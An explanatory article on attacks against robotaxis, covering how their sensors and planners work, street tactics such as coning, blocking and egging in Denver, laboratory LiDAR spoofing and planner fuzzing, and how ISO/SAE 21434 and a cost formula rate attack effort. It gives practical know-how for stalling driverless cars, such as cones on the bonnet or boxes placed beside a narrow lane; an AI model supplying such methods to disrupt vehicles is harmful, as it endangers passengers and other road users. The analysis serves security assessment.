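# Cheap street attacks and expert laboratory attacks on driverless cars, and how attack costs fall over time

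## How a driverless car senses, decides and stops

A driverless car drives itself with nobody ready to take over, and a robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers. Police in Denver say a man has obstructed robotaxis with his car and with traffic cones and thrown eggs at them about 30 times since September 2026 (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*). In laboratories, researchers have made a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, report a vehicle that was not there. *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), traces this attack from the sensor to the brakes. Either method can stop a car, but obstructing it takes no technical knowledge, while making its LiDAR report a false vehicle takes a great deal. How the car gets from sensing an obstacle to stopping helps explain why.

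Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now has around 4,000 cars on the road in 15 US cities, according to InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There*. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, according to state regulator data cited in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Tesla, Zoox and Motional are also expanding. Much of the public detail about how robotaxis work comes from Waymo, which has a product to promote, so its descriptions are better evidence of how the system is meant to work than of how well it works.

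### From the sensors to the brakes

Suppose a person steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a robotaxi travelling at 25 miles per hour. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four LiDARs and six radars, with overlapping views that reach up to 500 metres (Waymo, 2024). Several of these sensors will detect the person at once, and each supplies different information.

A camera produces a flat image. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), another survey of attacks on these systems, describes how software draws a box around the person in the image, attaches a label such as "pedestrian" and adds a confidence score. Cameras are cheap, and they are the sensors that can read a sign or tell a red light from a green one. They work badly in poor light, and software has to infer distance from the image.

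LiDAR measures the distance directly by timing the echo of a light pulse. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so if the echo returns after 267 billionths of a second, the light has travelled 80 metres out and back, and the person is 40 metres away. Many echoes form a three-dimensional cloud of points, and software looks for clusters shaped like a person or a car. Spoofing means feeding a sensor a false signal that it treats as real. LiDAR can be spoofed because a well-timed pulse of light from another source can pass for an echo.

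Radar sends out radio waves and compares them with their reflections to measure an object's distance and its speed towards or away from the car. It works in fog and rain but gives only a coarse outline of the object.

The next step is sensor fusion, which combines data from several kinds of sensor so that one can correct another. Khan and colleagues describe two ways to do it. In late fusion, each sensor's software first finds objects separately. A matching step then projects the LiDAR's box onto the camera image and treats the two boxes as one object if they overlap enough, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Early fusion merges the raw or lightly processed data before any software looks for objects, which lets a model learn from all the sensors jointly but requires more computing power and precise calibration. With either method, designers must decide what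 the car does when the sensors disagree. If a detection by one sensor is enough, the car will brake for objects that aren't there, but if all the sensors must agree, it may miss a real person whom the cameras cannot pick out in the dark. Khan and colleagues argue that this reconciling step itself becomes a target for attack.

One frame of data is rarely enough to act on, so a tracker links detections over successive frames and treats the person at the kerb as one object with a position, a direction and a speed. It can discard a blip that appears only once, and keep track of an object through a few frames in which the detector misses it. Tracking can therefore hinder or help an attacker, and Zhang and colleagues account for this in their method. They grade an injected error as only moderately continuous if it succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames, but allow for the tracker to fill the gaps.

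The software then predicts where each tracked object will go. At a normal walking pace, the person needs about two seconds to reach the middle of the lane, and in that time the car covers 22 of the 40 metres. The planner therefore has to respond to a predicted conflict. It generates possible paths and speeds, picks one, and passes it to the controls as commands for steering, acceleration and braking. Braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, a car at 25 miles per hour stops in about 21 metres, so it can slow down normally for a person 40 metres away but would need an emergency stop for one at 10 metres. Distance matters just as much for a false obstacle. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, a phantom triggers hard braking only if it is close or if its movement leads the software to predict that it soon will be.

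Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data over time, and a slower vision-language model for scenes that need interpretation. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, the slower model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route, even if the lane beside the fire is physically clear. A separate software layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The car also works out its own position from satellite signals, motion sensors and a detailed stored map. An error there makes the car misjudge where it is, whereas a phantom obstacle makes it misjudge what is around it.

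Other makers' cars may not have all these stages. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says competitors increasingly rely on single "end-to-end" systems, in which one model turns sensor data into driving commands. Zhang and colleagues leave such systems out of their survey. This gap matters because we can learn little about a car without a separate tracker from an attack that depends on fooling one.

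### What the car does when the software is unsure

Sometimes the right path is unclear even when the sensors agree on what is there. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones. The car can send a remote worker a question about which lane the cones close. The worker looks at live camera feeds and a 3D view of the sensor data before answering, and in harder cases can propose a path. The car's software stays in charge throughout and may reject the advice. The car may also stop if that looks safest, then either set off again by itself or wait for a roadside crew to collect it.

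These workers answer requests from the cars and do not monitor each car continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000, or about one for every 43 cars. This few are enough because most requests are short and the car resolves many of them before an answer arrives. Deliberate blocking is different because a remote worker can help the car interpret an obstacle such as a traffic cone but cannot remove it.

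Some companies let remote staff do more than others. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, limits them to giving information and advice, according to its reply to questions from US Senator Edward Markey (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). In the same set of company letters, Tesla says its remote staff can take direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour. Waymo told the senator that it does not use remote drivers. Its staff have a tool that can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 Waymo had never used it outside training. When a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, a police officer got in and drove the car away, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026). Remote staff can also give wrong advice. In 2021, they gave incorrect guidance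 to a Waymo van that had been confused by cones, and the van twice drove off as help reached it or was about to, according to Engadget's *Waymo had to rescue an autonomous van*.

A driverless car does not move if somebody is close to it. Griffith's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* describes how this left three passengers stuck in a Waymo in San Francisco in January 2026. A man punched the windows, tried to lift the car and threatened to kill them. Waymo's support line told the passengers that it would not direct the car away while someone stood nearby, and riders cannot take the wheel. The car left after about six minutes, once the man had wandered far enough away.

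Griffith notes that a taxi driver would have driven away. The case for the rule is that a car loses time if it stops needlessly but can kill someone if it fails to stop when it should. To behave like the taxi driver, the software would have to distinguish an attacker from a drunk, a confused pedestrian or a person asking for help, and be right nearly every time. Stopping can also be dangerous. In August 2026 a Waymo in Denver stopped in a travel lane, which the company said was to yield to a pedestrian waiting on the kerb. A van pulled up behind it, and a car then struck the van and pushed it into the Waymo. CBS Colorado's *Denver drivers question Waymo behavior after chain-reaction crash* reports minor injuries to both drivers.

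A cone placed on the bonnet can stop a car because the software treats it as an active construction hazard that it cannot pass, according to Cuthbertson in *Man accused of 'trapping' Waymos and pelting them with eggs*. But the software has to interpret what a cone means, and it sometimes gets this wrong. Denver7's *Not pumping the brakes* reports that Waymo recalled over 3,800 vehicles for a software fix in June 2026, after a car entered a closed freeway construction zone. A San Francisco passenger told ABC7, in *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), that his Waymo went through the cones and then sped up. In Denver, a Waymo drove into a street market that was closed to traffic, but stopped whenever it detected people nearby, according to The Daily Beast's *Vendors Stunned as Driverless Waymo Goes Rogue at Market*. These few incidents cannot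 establish a rate, but they suggest that a person stops a robotaxi more dependably than a cone does.

### Driverless cars and driver-assistance systems

A standard from the professional body SAE International sorts automated driving into six levels, from 0 to 5. At level 2, the software steers and controls speed while a human watches the road and stays responsible. Many ordinary new cars have a driver-assistance system of this kind. At level 3, the human may look away but must take over on request. Robotaxis are level 4, which means they need no human within a defined area and set of conditions. A level 5 car would need no human in any area or conditions.

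Researchers tested many of the published attacks on driver-assistance (level 2) systems, which are easier to buy and take apart than a robotaxi. The results may not apply to robotaxis. A driver-assistance system may rely on cameras, perhaps with radar, so a printed pattern that fools its camera software has few other checks to get past. To affect a Waymo robotaxi, the same pattern would also have to get past LiDAR, radar, a stored map and a separate check on the planned path. But a robotaxi has no person at the wheel to brake or steer when the software errs, as a level 2 car does.

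Conversely, coning, which means stopping a driverless car by placing a traffic cone on or in front of it, is close to useless against a car with a driver, who can get out and move the cone. How much driver-assistance and driverless systems differ also depends on the maker. Tesla sells a camera-based driver-assistance system and has run a driverless service in Austin since June 2025, so a weakness in the first is a fair reason to look for the same weakness in the second, but a much weaker reason to expect it in a Waymo.

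### What attackers want, and what counts as success

An attacker may want to:

- stop the car, as a protest or to block a street
- damage or soil it
- rob or frighten the people inside
- misdirect it, to the wrong lane or the wrong place
- cause a crash

The first three take little effort or skill, because the car stops itself out of caution. Once a person or a cone has stopped it, the car sits on a public street, either unattended or with passengers locked inside. Misdirection is harder, because it requires a specific error about where the car is or where the road goes, and that error must agree well enough with the map and the other sensors that the car doesn't reject it. To cause a crash through the sensors, an attacker needs an error that persists through the whole chain and occurs when the car could hit another vehicle, a person or a wall. An unneeded stop can also lead to a collision,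 but that depends on the driver behind.

What an attacker can do to the software depends on how much they know about it. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the software, including the numerical weights of its neural networks, and can calculate which small change to an image will do the most harm to the result. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and can only observe how the system responds to inputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Someone outside Waymo has no copy of the models that run in its cars, so a common approach is to build the attack on an available model and hope that it also works on Waymo's. An attack transfers if it works on a model other than the one it was built on. It can fail to transfer for ordinary reasons, such as different training data or a different camera.

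An attack succeeds at the system level only if it changes what the whole car does, by making it brake, swerve or fail to stop. A sticker that makes an image-recognition program misread a stop sign has caused an error in one component. Zhang and colleagues stress this difference because a false reading matters only if it gets through fusion and the later stages and alters the car's physical behaviour. The Denver man's cones succeed at the system level without causing any component to fail, since a car that halts in front of a cone is doing what its makers intended. The sticker may not succeed at that level. Even if a detector misread the sign in most frames, the car could still stop because the stored map lists a stop sign at that corner or because the tracker kept a correct reading from a moment earlier.

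## How the cost of an attack is measured

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) reports that equipment for briefly disturbing a chip's power supply, to make the chip skip a security check, starts at tens of US dollars. A couple of traffic cones cost about the same. But anyone who buys a cone can use it to stop a robotaxi that same day, while the first person to attack a particular family of chips needs weeks or months of testing to learn how it responds.

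The price of materials is a poor measure of what an attack costs. It leaves out the attacker's time, training and failed attempts, which usually cost far more than the parts when the attack is new. It also leaves out the risk of punishment, which can easily outweigh the price of a traffic cone.

Car makers need a better measure to decide which attacks are worth defending against. Their main reference is the standard ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), which defines the feasibility of an attack as the ease of carrying it out. Assessors combine feasibility with the harm the attack would do to get a risk value from 1 to 5. UN Regulation No. 155 requires a risk assessment before a new type of vehicle can be approved, and manufacturers use the standard to meet that requirement.

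An annex to the standard gives three example methods for rating the feasibility of an attack, none of them mandatory. The simplest is based only on how close the attacker has to get, so an attack over a network rates "high" and one that needs physical access rates "very low". Another uses a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a general scheme for rating software flaws. The formula multiplies 8.22 by four numbers, for the type of access, the complexity of the attack, the privileges it requires and whether a user has to do something. Breier and Hou calculate that an attack needing physical access can score at most 0.91, which is 8.22 × 0.20 for physical access × 0.556 for the other three numbers combined. Such an attack therefore always rates "very low", which covers any score up to 1.05.

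Putting a cone on a car's bonnet requires physical access to the car, so both methods would rate coning as barely feasible, although the Denver case suggests that it is easy. The remaining method, attack potential, adds up the effort an attack takes, so it can rate coning and a laser attack differently.

### Five factors and their points

Assessors using the attack-potential method score five factors and add up the points. More points mean more effort, so an attack with a low total gets a "high" feasibility rating.

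Elapsed time covers finding a weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. The lowest level of expertise is that of a layman. A proficient attacker is familiar with how the system's security behaves, and an expert also knows the hardware, the algorithms and attack techniques. Some attacks need several experts from different fields.

Knowledge of the target depends on how closely the maker guards the information the attacker needs. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) explains the levels by who holds the information. Organisations may share restricted information with each other, confidential information stays inside one organisation, and only a few people have access to strictly confidential information. The window of opportunity is how much access an attacker can get to the target, and for how long. Equipment is standard if it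 is readily available, specialised if it takes moderate effort to obtain, and bespoke if it has to be specially made.

These are the standard's example values. They appear in Breier and Hou and in *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023), a paper on drawing attacks as diagrams.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day: 0; up to 1 week: 1; up to 1 month: 4; up to 6 months: 17; more than 6 months: 19 |
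| Expertise | layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

| Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|
| 0–13 | High |
| 14–19 | Medium |
| 20–24 | Low |
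| 25 or more | Very low |

The highest possible total is 57. The "high" band includes attacks that most people would call difficult. For example, an attack that takes an expert (6), restricted information (3) and specialised equipment (4) totals 13 and still rates "high", so the total is often more informative than the label.

The steps between levels are also uneven. An attack that takes five weeks to develop gets 13 more points than one that takes four, which alone can move it from "high" to "low". A change in what the attacker has to know can do the same. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) simulated two attacks that feed false data to a lane-keeping system. They did similar damage and were about equally hard to detect, but the first relied on the maker's design data and the second only on recordings of traffic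 on the car's internal network. The second scored 13 points fewer and rated "high" instead of "low". Knowledge is worth at most 11 points, so the second attack must also have been easier in some other respect.

### Scoring a cone and a laser

The standard covers a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, and coning does not tamper with them. But its five factors apply well enough for a comparison. The scores below are illustrative judgements, and another assessor could reasonably give different ones.

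| Factor | Coning | First laser attack on a LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 | 17 |
| Expertise | 0 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 1 | 37 |
| Feasibility | High | Very low |

Coning takes minutes and no training. The knowledge is public because news reports have described it, and a cone is standard equipment. Coning gets its single point for access, because the attacker has to be within reach of a robotaxi when it slows down or stops. In a city with hundreds of robotaxis, an assessor could reasonably give 0 for access too.

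For the laser attack, suppose a team wants to be the first to make a particular LiDAR report a vehicle that is not there. The team has to establish that the attack is possible, build the equipment and test it. A guess of between one and six months for this work gives a score of seventeen points.

Expertise gets a score of 6 because, in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), the attackers set the distance of a false point by controlling the timing of laser pulses to billionths of a second. The same paper notes that more advanced equipment could produce more false points. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) also treats the attacker's hardware as the limit on what the attack can do. This supports a score of 7 for bespoke equipment, although a team that used only instruments already on the market would get 4.

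The score for knowledge depends on the version of the attack. The 2019 attack assumed full knowledge of the car's perception software, but the 2020 version did not. Three points would fit a team that needs some unpublished details of the sensor but not the software. The score for access is also debatable. According to the 2020 paper, an attacker could target a car waiting at traffic lights, which would be fairly easy to reach. A moving car is harder to attack because the false signal has to keep pace with it, according to *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR. Four points for access is a compromise between these two cases.

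Most changes to these scores leave the rating at "very low". If the team needed strictly confidential software, the knowledge score would rise to 11 and the total to 45. If it needed only public information and specialised equipment, and the car was standing at a light, the total would be 28. Both totals are in the same band as 37. Time makes more difference. A team that finished within a month would score 4 for time instead of 17, which would lower the total to 24 and raise the rating to "low". With all the changes that lower the total combined, the laser attack scores 15, or "medium", while coning still scores 1.

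### Where assessors disagree

Published versions of the scale differ most on time. *Systematic Risk Characterisation of Hardware Threats to Automotive Systems* (Pickford, Attale and colleagues, 2024) gives only 4 points for up to six months and 10 for up to three years. *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting) gives the same values and labels them as table I.7 of the standard. The annexes in the standard's 2021 final draft end at H, so that draft has no table I.7, and the version that gives 17 points for up to six months is safer to use. With the values in the two papers, the laser attack totals 24 and rates "low".

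Some assessors leave out time. *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) rates 35 papers describing attacks on cameras and the software behind them. The team excluded elapsed time because most of these attacks exploit characteristics of the hardware, which they thought would distort the score. Leaving out time makes attacks look easier, because the highest possible total drops from 57 to 38 while the bands stay the same. The laser attack would lose 17 points and rate "low". The team also based the window of opportunity on the distance at which each attack had been tested.

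Even so, their results show that not every laboratory attack is difficult. Two of the attacks they rated, both of which use light to disrupt what the camera sees, require only standard equipment and little skill. In both respects, they are much closer to coning than to the laser attack on a LiDAR. People without research expertise may therefore be able to carry out some attacks that first appeared in research papers.

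Two assessors can also use the same scale and reach different totals. Röttgermann and colleagues expect scores to vary because each factor requires expert judgement. Breier and Hou cite criticism from within the car industry that the results are inconsistent and often unrealistic, and that analysts have very different ideas of what "window of opportunity" means. In Breier and Hou's example of an attack on a car's electronics, an owner gets 0 points for this factor because they have unlimited access to the part, while a stranger who has to remove it and put it back unnoticed gets 10.

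In *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025) find that six of the seven steps in the standard's risk assessment depend on expert opinion. They propose reporting an objectivity index with each result. The index averages four scores between 0 and 1, for the experts' certainty, peer review, use of measuring tools and impartiality. But the experts assign these scores themselves, so a biased group could rate itself as impartial.

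Their other proposal, which is more useful for driverless cars, adds the vehicle's level of automation as a sixth factor, because a driver or remote operator may be able to limit an attack's effect. The original five factors give coning the same score whether or not the car has a driver, although coning hardly works on a car that has one.

### Cost per use

The car standard does not score the effort of inventing an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. Pickford and colleagues give 14 points, or "medium", to a method of copying the key of a Tesla Model X, and half of those points are for bespoke equipment. They say that building the device takes specialist skill and extensive knowledge of the key, but that using it takes much less expertise. According to Breier and Hou, the rules for certifying smart cards score the discovery of an attack separately from its repetition on another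 card.

A simple formula does:

average cost per use = F/n + v + pL

F is the development cost, paid once to find the attack and make it work, and n is the number of times anyone uses the attack. The other terms are the cost per use. Each use takes materials and time worth v and has a probability p of being punished. L is the size of that punishment in money, including fines, damages and lost earnings.

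The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the laser attack costs $200,000 to develop and $50 in materials and time per use, with a 1% chance each time of a punishment worth $5,000. Coning costs nothing to develop and $5 per use, with a 2% chance each time of a punishment worth $1,000.

| Invented figures | Laser, n = 1 | Laser, n = 10,000 | Coning, any n |
|---|---|---|---|
| F/n | $200,000 | $20 | $0 |
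| v | $50 | $50 | $5 |
| pL | $50 | $50 | $20 |
| Average cost per use | $200,100 | $120 | $25 |

If the laser attack is used only once, nearly all of its cost is development. At 2,000 uses, the development cost per use falls to $100, which equals the cost of carrying out each attack. At 10,000 uses it is only $20, for an average total of $120, and further uses lower the average little. However many people share the development cost, the average stays above $100, or four times the cost of coning. To bring it down to the cost of coning, somebody would have to reduce the time the laser attack takes or the risk of punishment.

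An average also does not show who pays. If a university develops an attack and publishes the method, the next attacker does not have to repay the university's $200,000. They pay v and pL, plus the cost of reproducing the work, which may be high if the paper leaves out important details. If the inventor sells a finished device instead, the price has to cover the development cost, so the buyers share it.

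The punishment term is also an average. A 2% chance of losing $1,000 counts as $20 per use, but a repeat attacker takes that chance every time. Over 30 uses, the probability of being punished at least once is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. In practice, the chance may rise with each attack as the police and the operator learn whom to look for. Attackers may also misjudge the chance, and they decide based on their own estimate.

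The formula counts uses, whether or not they succeed. If half of all attempts fail, each success costs twice as much as each use. This matters more for the laser than for the cone, because a laboratory success rate may not hold on the road.

The points and the formula only partly overlap. Most of what assessors score under elapsed time, expertise and knowledge belongs in F, and getting access to the car belongs in v. Equipment belongs in F if one device can be used for many attacks, but in v if every attack uses one up. None of the five factors measures the risk of punishment or the number of people who will share the development cost. An assessor needs estimates of both to predict how often people will attack robotaxis.

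### Ratings that go out of date

An attack can become easier after a car's designers have rated it. In *PSP Framework*, Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) object that the standard's models use fixed weights, which can give misleading results. They give the example of reprogramming an engine's control unit. The distance-based method rates the feasibility of this attack as low because it requires physical access, yet the attack is common, and often the attackers are the owners, who have unlimited time with the car.

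The objection is partly fair. The standard expects makers to keep reassessing risk, and one of its clauses covers gathering information for this until support for the vehicle ends. Its point values are only examples, so a company may change them. Breier and Hou add that assessors should score time and expertise against what experts know on the day of the rating. In one of their examples, a chip attack that scores 27 for its inventor scores 11 for someone who copies the published procedure. A maker can therefore keep its ratings current under the existing rules, but someone has to notice that the attack has become easier and rate it again.

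Oberti and colleagues want outside data to prompt these changes. Their software searches Twitter for hashtags about particular kinds of tampering, ranks each kind by the number of posts, views and interactions, and uses the ranking to adjust the standard's weights. Physical reprogramming was the most feasible route when they included all the posts they had collected, but attacks through the diagnostic port inside the car overtook it when they included only recent posts. They say this shift matches an industry report.

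This shows that the method can pick up a trend, but also that the rating depends on the period the analyst chooses. Posts also measure interest in an attack, which may have little to do with how easy it is, since a spectacular failed attack could attract more views than a successful one.

The framework also has a financial method, which resembles the F/n + v part of the formula above. It first estimates the size of the market by multiplying the number of likely buyers by the most they would pay. It then works out how many sales would cover the cost of developing the attack, with no allowance for punishment. Suppose, again with invented figures, that development costs $200,000, each device costs $100 to make and buyers will pay $500. A single seller breaks even after 200,000 ÷ (500 − 100), or 500 sales. Oberti and colleagues multiply the development cost by the number of competing attackers,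 so with four attackers the break-even point rises to 2,000 sales. If the market is smaller than that, they treat the attack as less feasible, because nobody can profit from selling it.

Neither method applies directly to attacks on robotaxis. Oberti and colleagues adjust the weights only for tampering that the vehicle's owner approves, because most of the threats they find on social media are of this kind. For thefts and other attacks by outsiders, they keep the standard's weights. A robotaxi's owner is usually the company that runs it, and that company does not approve of attacks with cones or lasers. To update the ratings of these attacks, an assessor would need other data, such as police reports and operators' incident records.

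## What people do to driverless cars on the street

A street-level attack is one that a person without technical training can carry out with everyday objects or a ready-made tool. Some of these attacks stop the car by triggering its safety responses, for example by putting a cone on the bonnet. Others misuse the ride service, such as by ordering cars that nobody means to ride in. The rest simply damage the car, through slashed tyres, graffiti or arson, as also happens to cars with drivers. A single incident can combine these types, because a stopped car is easy to damage.

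### Cones and people in the way

Coning became widely known in July 2023, when a San Francisco activist group called Safe Street Rebel posted a TikTok video of it. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the group was campaigning against the expansion of Waymo and its rival Cruise, which later lost its state permits. The campaign came ahead of a vote on that expansion, according to Fortune (2024). The San Francisco broadcaster KQED says the activists disabled many robotaxis and calls the episode "largely non-destructive".

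A car may be able to steer round a cone on the road if there is room, but a cone on the bonnet moves with the car, which has to wait until somebody lifts it off. The cone can also block a sensor's view. Press accounts differ on which effect matters more. Cuthbertson says that the software treats the cone as a construction hazard, while Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, says that the cones obstruct the cameras. Both may contribute. In one San Francisco case the sensors seem to have been the target. Prosecutors allege that on 4 July 2025 a man dived onto the bonnet of a Waymo and put a cone on its sensors, according to CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco*.

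A person can stop a driverless car just as a cone can. 404 Media interviewed a woman whose Waymo was waiting at a red light when a man walked up and stood in front of it. The car stayed still, and its screen displayed a message that help would come shortly. The man and a companion stayed for a few minutes, gesturing at her to call them and ignoring her when she told them to get out of the way. After they left, the car remained stalled until she contacted Waymo's support staff through the screen. The three passengers trapped in San Francisco in January 2026 waited about six minutes for their attacker to leave. In both cases the people outside decided how long the car would stay, and they needed only time to do it.

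### Denver, autumn 2026

A man in Denver used his car, cones and eggs against Waymo's driverless cars. Waymo began carrying passengers there in September 2026 and has more than 100 vehicles in the city. According to a police report filed in October, the man stopped his car in front of a Waymo, took cones from the boot and placed them around the Waymo to block it in. He threw some of the eggs from inside his car and others after getting out, according to a newspaper's account of the police report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* reports that he sometimes left the cones in place when he drove off.

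At least one of the cars had a passenger, who filmed the attack. He said that he was more shocked than scared, and that he doubted the man had noticed him. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* relays his account from The New York Times.

A Waymo investigator told a detective that the company had recorded about 30 incidents involving the same suspect. Waymo authorised its investigators to take seven of the incidents to the police and seek criminal charges. Prosecutors refused to bring charges. A deputy district attorney called the case a civil matter, and a spokesman for the office told the Denver Post that it saw no crime because the cars were undamaged.

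The office has since changed its position. The same spokesman told the news site Denverite that the office was collecting evidence of possible damage to the cars and would work with the City Attorney to find a legal way to stop the behaviour. Prosecutors had not charged anyone by 3 December 2026, and Stumpf reports that officials were still considering whether the man had committed a crime. The police have not named him.

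Waymo disputes that there was no damage, saying it had to take the cars out of service and pay for professional cleaning. It is unclear how much it paid. Tangermann puts the total at roughly $2,000, and Jalopnik and Attack of the Fanboy also give about $2,000 so far. Cuthbertson gives $800 to $2,000 per vehicle. Stumpf's wording, "up to $2,000 to clean the egged cars", could mean a total or a cost per vehicle. Counting outlets doesn't resolve this, because most of them are repeating the Denver Post, Denverite or The New York Times.

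A total of $2,000 for 30 incidents would be about $67 each, which is many times the price of a carton of eggs but seems too little to collect a car and have it professionally cleaned. If the $2,000 covers only the seven cases that Waymo reported, it comes to about $286 each, which is easier to believe. At $800 to $2,000 per vehicle, 30 incidents would cost $24,000 to $60,000, so the true total could be 30 times the smallest published total.

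### Harmless objects that stop a car

The cones in Denver stood in the car's way, and a careful human driver would have stopped for them too. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for objects that stop a driverless car without being in its way. They examined the part of the software that decides whether to keep going, stop or change lanes.

Wan and colleagues expected to find such cases because designers lean towards caution, since one fatal crash can do a company more harm than many needless stops. They cite reports from Waymo, Volvo and Uber that people were already bullying the companies' cars, including drivers who noticed that Waymos were slow to pull away from stop signs and took advantage of it.

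To search for needless stops automatically, the team first defined them by writing rules for when a car should keep driving. For example, if every stationary object is outside the lane, the car should keep following the lane. Stopping for a box in the middle of the lane does not count as needless.

The PlanFuzz program starts from a recorded traffic scene and adds boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians or other vehicles in positions where, under the rules, the car should keep driving. It runs the planner on the altered scene and measures how close the code came to the branch that makes the car stop. It keeps the scenes that came closest, then alters and tests them again. The measurement is important because a planner's visible decision is usually all or nothing. Moving a box 10 centimetres may not visibly change what the car does, but it may bring the code much closer to a stop.

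The team tested three planners from two open-source driving systems, two versions of Baidu's Apollo and one of Autoware. They used 40 simulated recordings covering eight driving situations, such as following a lane or crossing a junction. PlanFuzz found nine flaws:

- seven could make the car stop permanently
- one could keep it from changing lanes, so that it might never reach its destination
- one could cause an emergency stop

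A separate comparison started from scenes already known to lead to these flaws. PlanFuzz found each flaw again in 46 seconds on average, while an existing general-purpose testing program found none in 24 hours.

One flaw in Apollo can make its planner treat an empty lane as blocked when there are stationary objects just outside both edges. The planner requires 0.4 metres between the car and any stationary object beside it. Its default car is 2.11 metres wide, so it needs 2.91 metres between an object on the left and one on the right, but some urban lanes are only 2.7 metres wide. Another flaw can make the planner treat bicycles parked beside a junction as traffic that arrived earlier, and wait for them to go, if the junction is one where every driver has to stop and the first to arrive goes first.

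Attacks using three of the flaws also worked in simulations of the complete driving software. In one, a car running Autoware stopped about 10 metres short of cardboard boxes beside an empty lane and was still there half an hour later. The evidence from a real vehicle is weaker because Autoware was not driving it. For safety, the researchers drove the car by hand through a marked lane in a car park, past a cardboard box and a rubbish bin, while its LiDAR recorded the scene. They then fed the recording to Autoware, which returned a decision to stop for every frame. This shows that the flaw also occurs with real sensor data.

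Wan and colleagues attribute eight of the nine flaws to excessive caution and the ninth to a probable programming error, which a patch could fix. The other eight are harder to fix because a smaller safety margin would prevent some needless stops but might also let the car pass too close to a real hazard. The team suggests a margin that shrinks at low speed, when a car needs less room, but leaves the design to future work.

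These results do not show how easily a commercial robotaxi would stop for a box on the pavement. The team had no access to any commercial fleet's code. PlanFuzz gave the planners exact positions for every object, which a real car has to estimate, and no remote worker told the simulated cars that the lane was clear. Apollo and Autoware also made these decisions with hand-written rules, so an end-to-end system might behave differently. Like any test that works by trying examples, PlanFuzz cannot prove that a planner has no flaws.

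Specialists needed the planner's source code to find these flaws, but somebody who learned of one from them would need only a cardboard box to exploit it. Using a box saves little money over coning, which is already cheap and doesn't depend on a flaw in the planner. The box's advantage is deniability, because it looks like rubbish left by the road.

### Fifty cars on a dead-end street

At dusk one evening in July 2025, about 50 people went to a dead-end street near Coit Tower in San Francisco and ordered a Waymo at the same time. The cars queued along the narrow street, but nobody got in. The cars left after about 10 minutes, and each person paid a $5 no-show fee, according to Hoodline's *So-Called 'First Waymo DDoS' Attack Came from Same Tech Prankster* (2025). Waymo then stopped all pick-ups and drop-offs within two blocks until the next morning. The organiser, a software engineer named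 Riley Walz, made the prank public on 12 October.

Later coverage makes the prank seem more recent and larger. Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered*, describes it in August 2026 without saying when it happened. Hong also says the company disabled rides until the next morning, but doesn't mention the two-block limit. Hoodline's article was written with the help of AI, which calls for some care, but it quotes Walz's own posts and is much more specific.

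Walz called the prank a DDoS (distributed denial of service), which in computing means flooding a service with requests from many machines until it can no longer serve its real users. The comparison is only partly right, because Waymo had over 2,000 vehicles when Hoodline reported the prank. The 50 cars were at most 2.5% of the fleet, and people elsewhere in the city could presumably still get a ride. Walz likened the effect to the end of a big concert. Three or four human drivers came up the street during the prank, and he said they laughed and drove round the queue.

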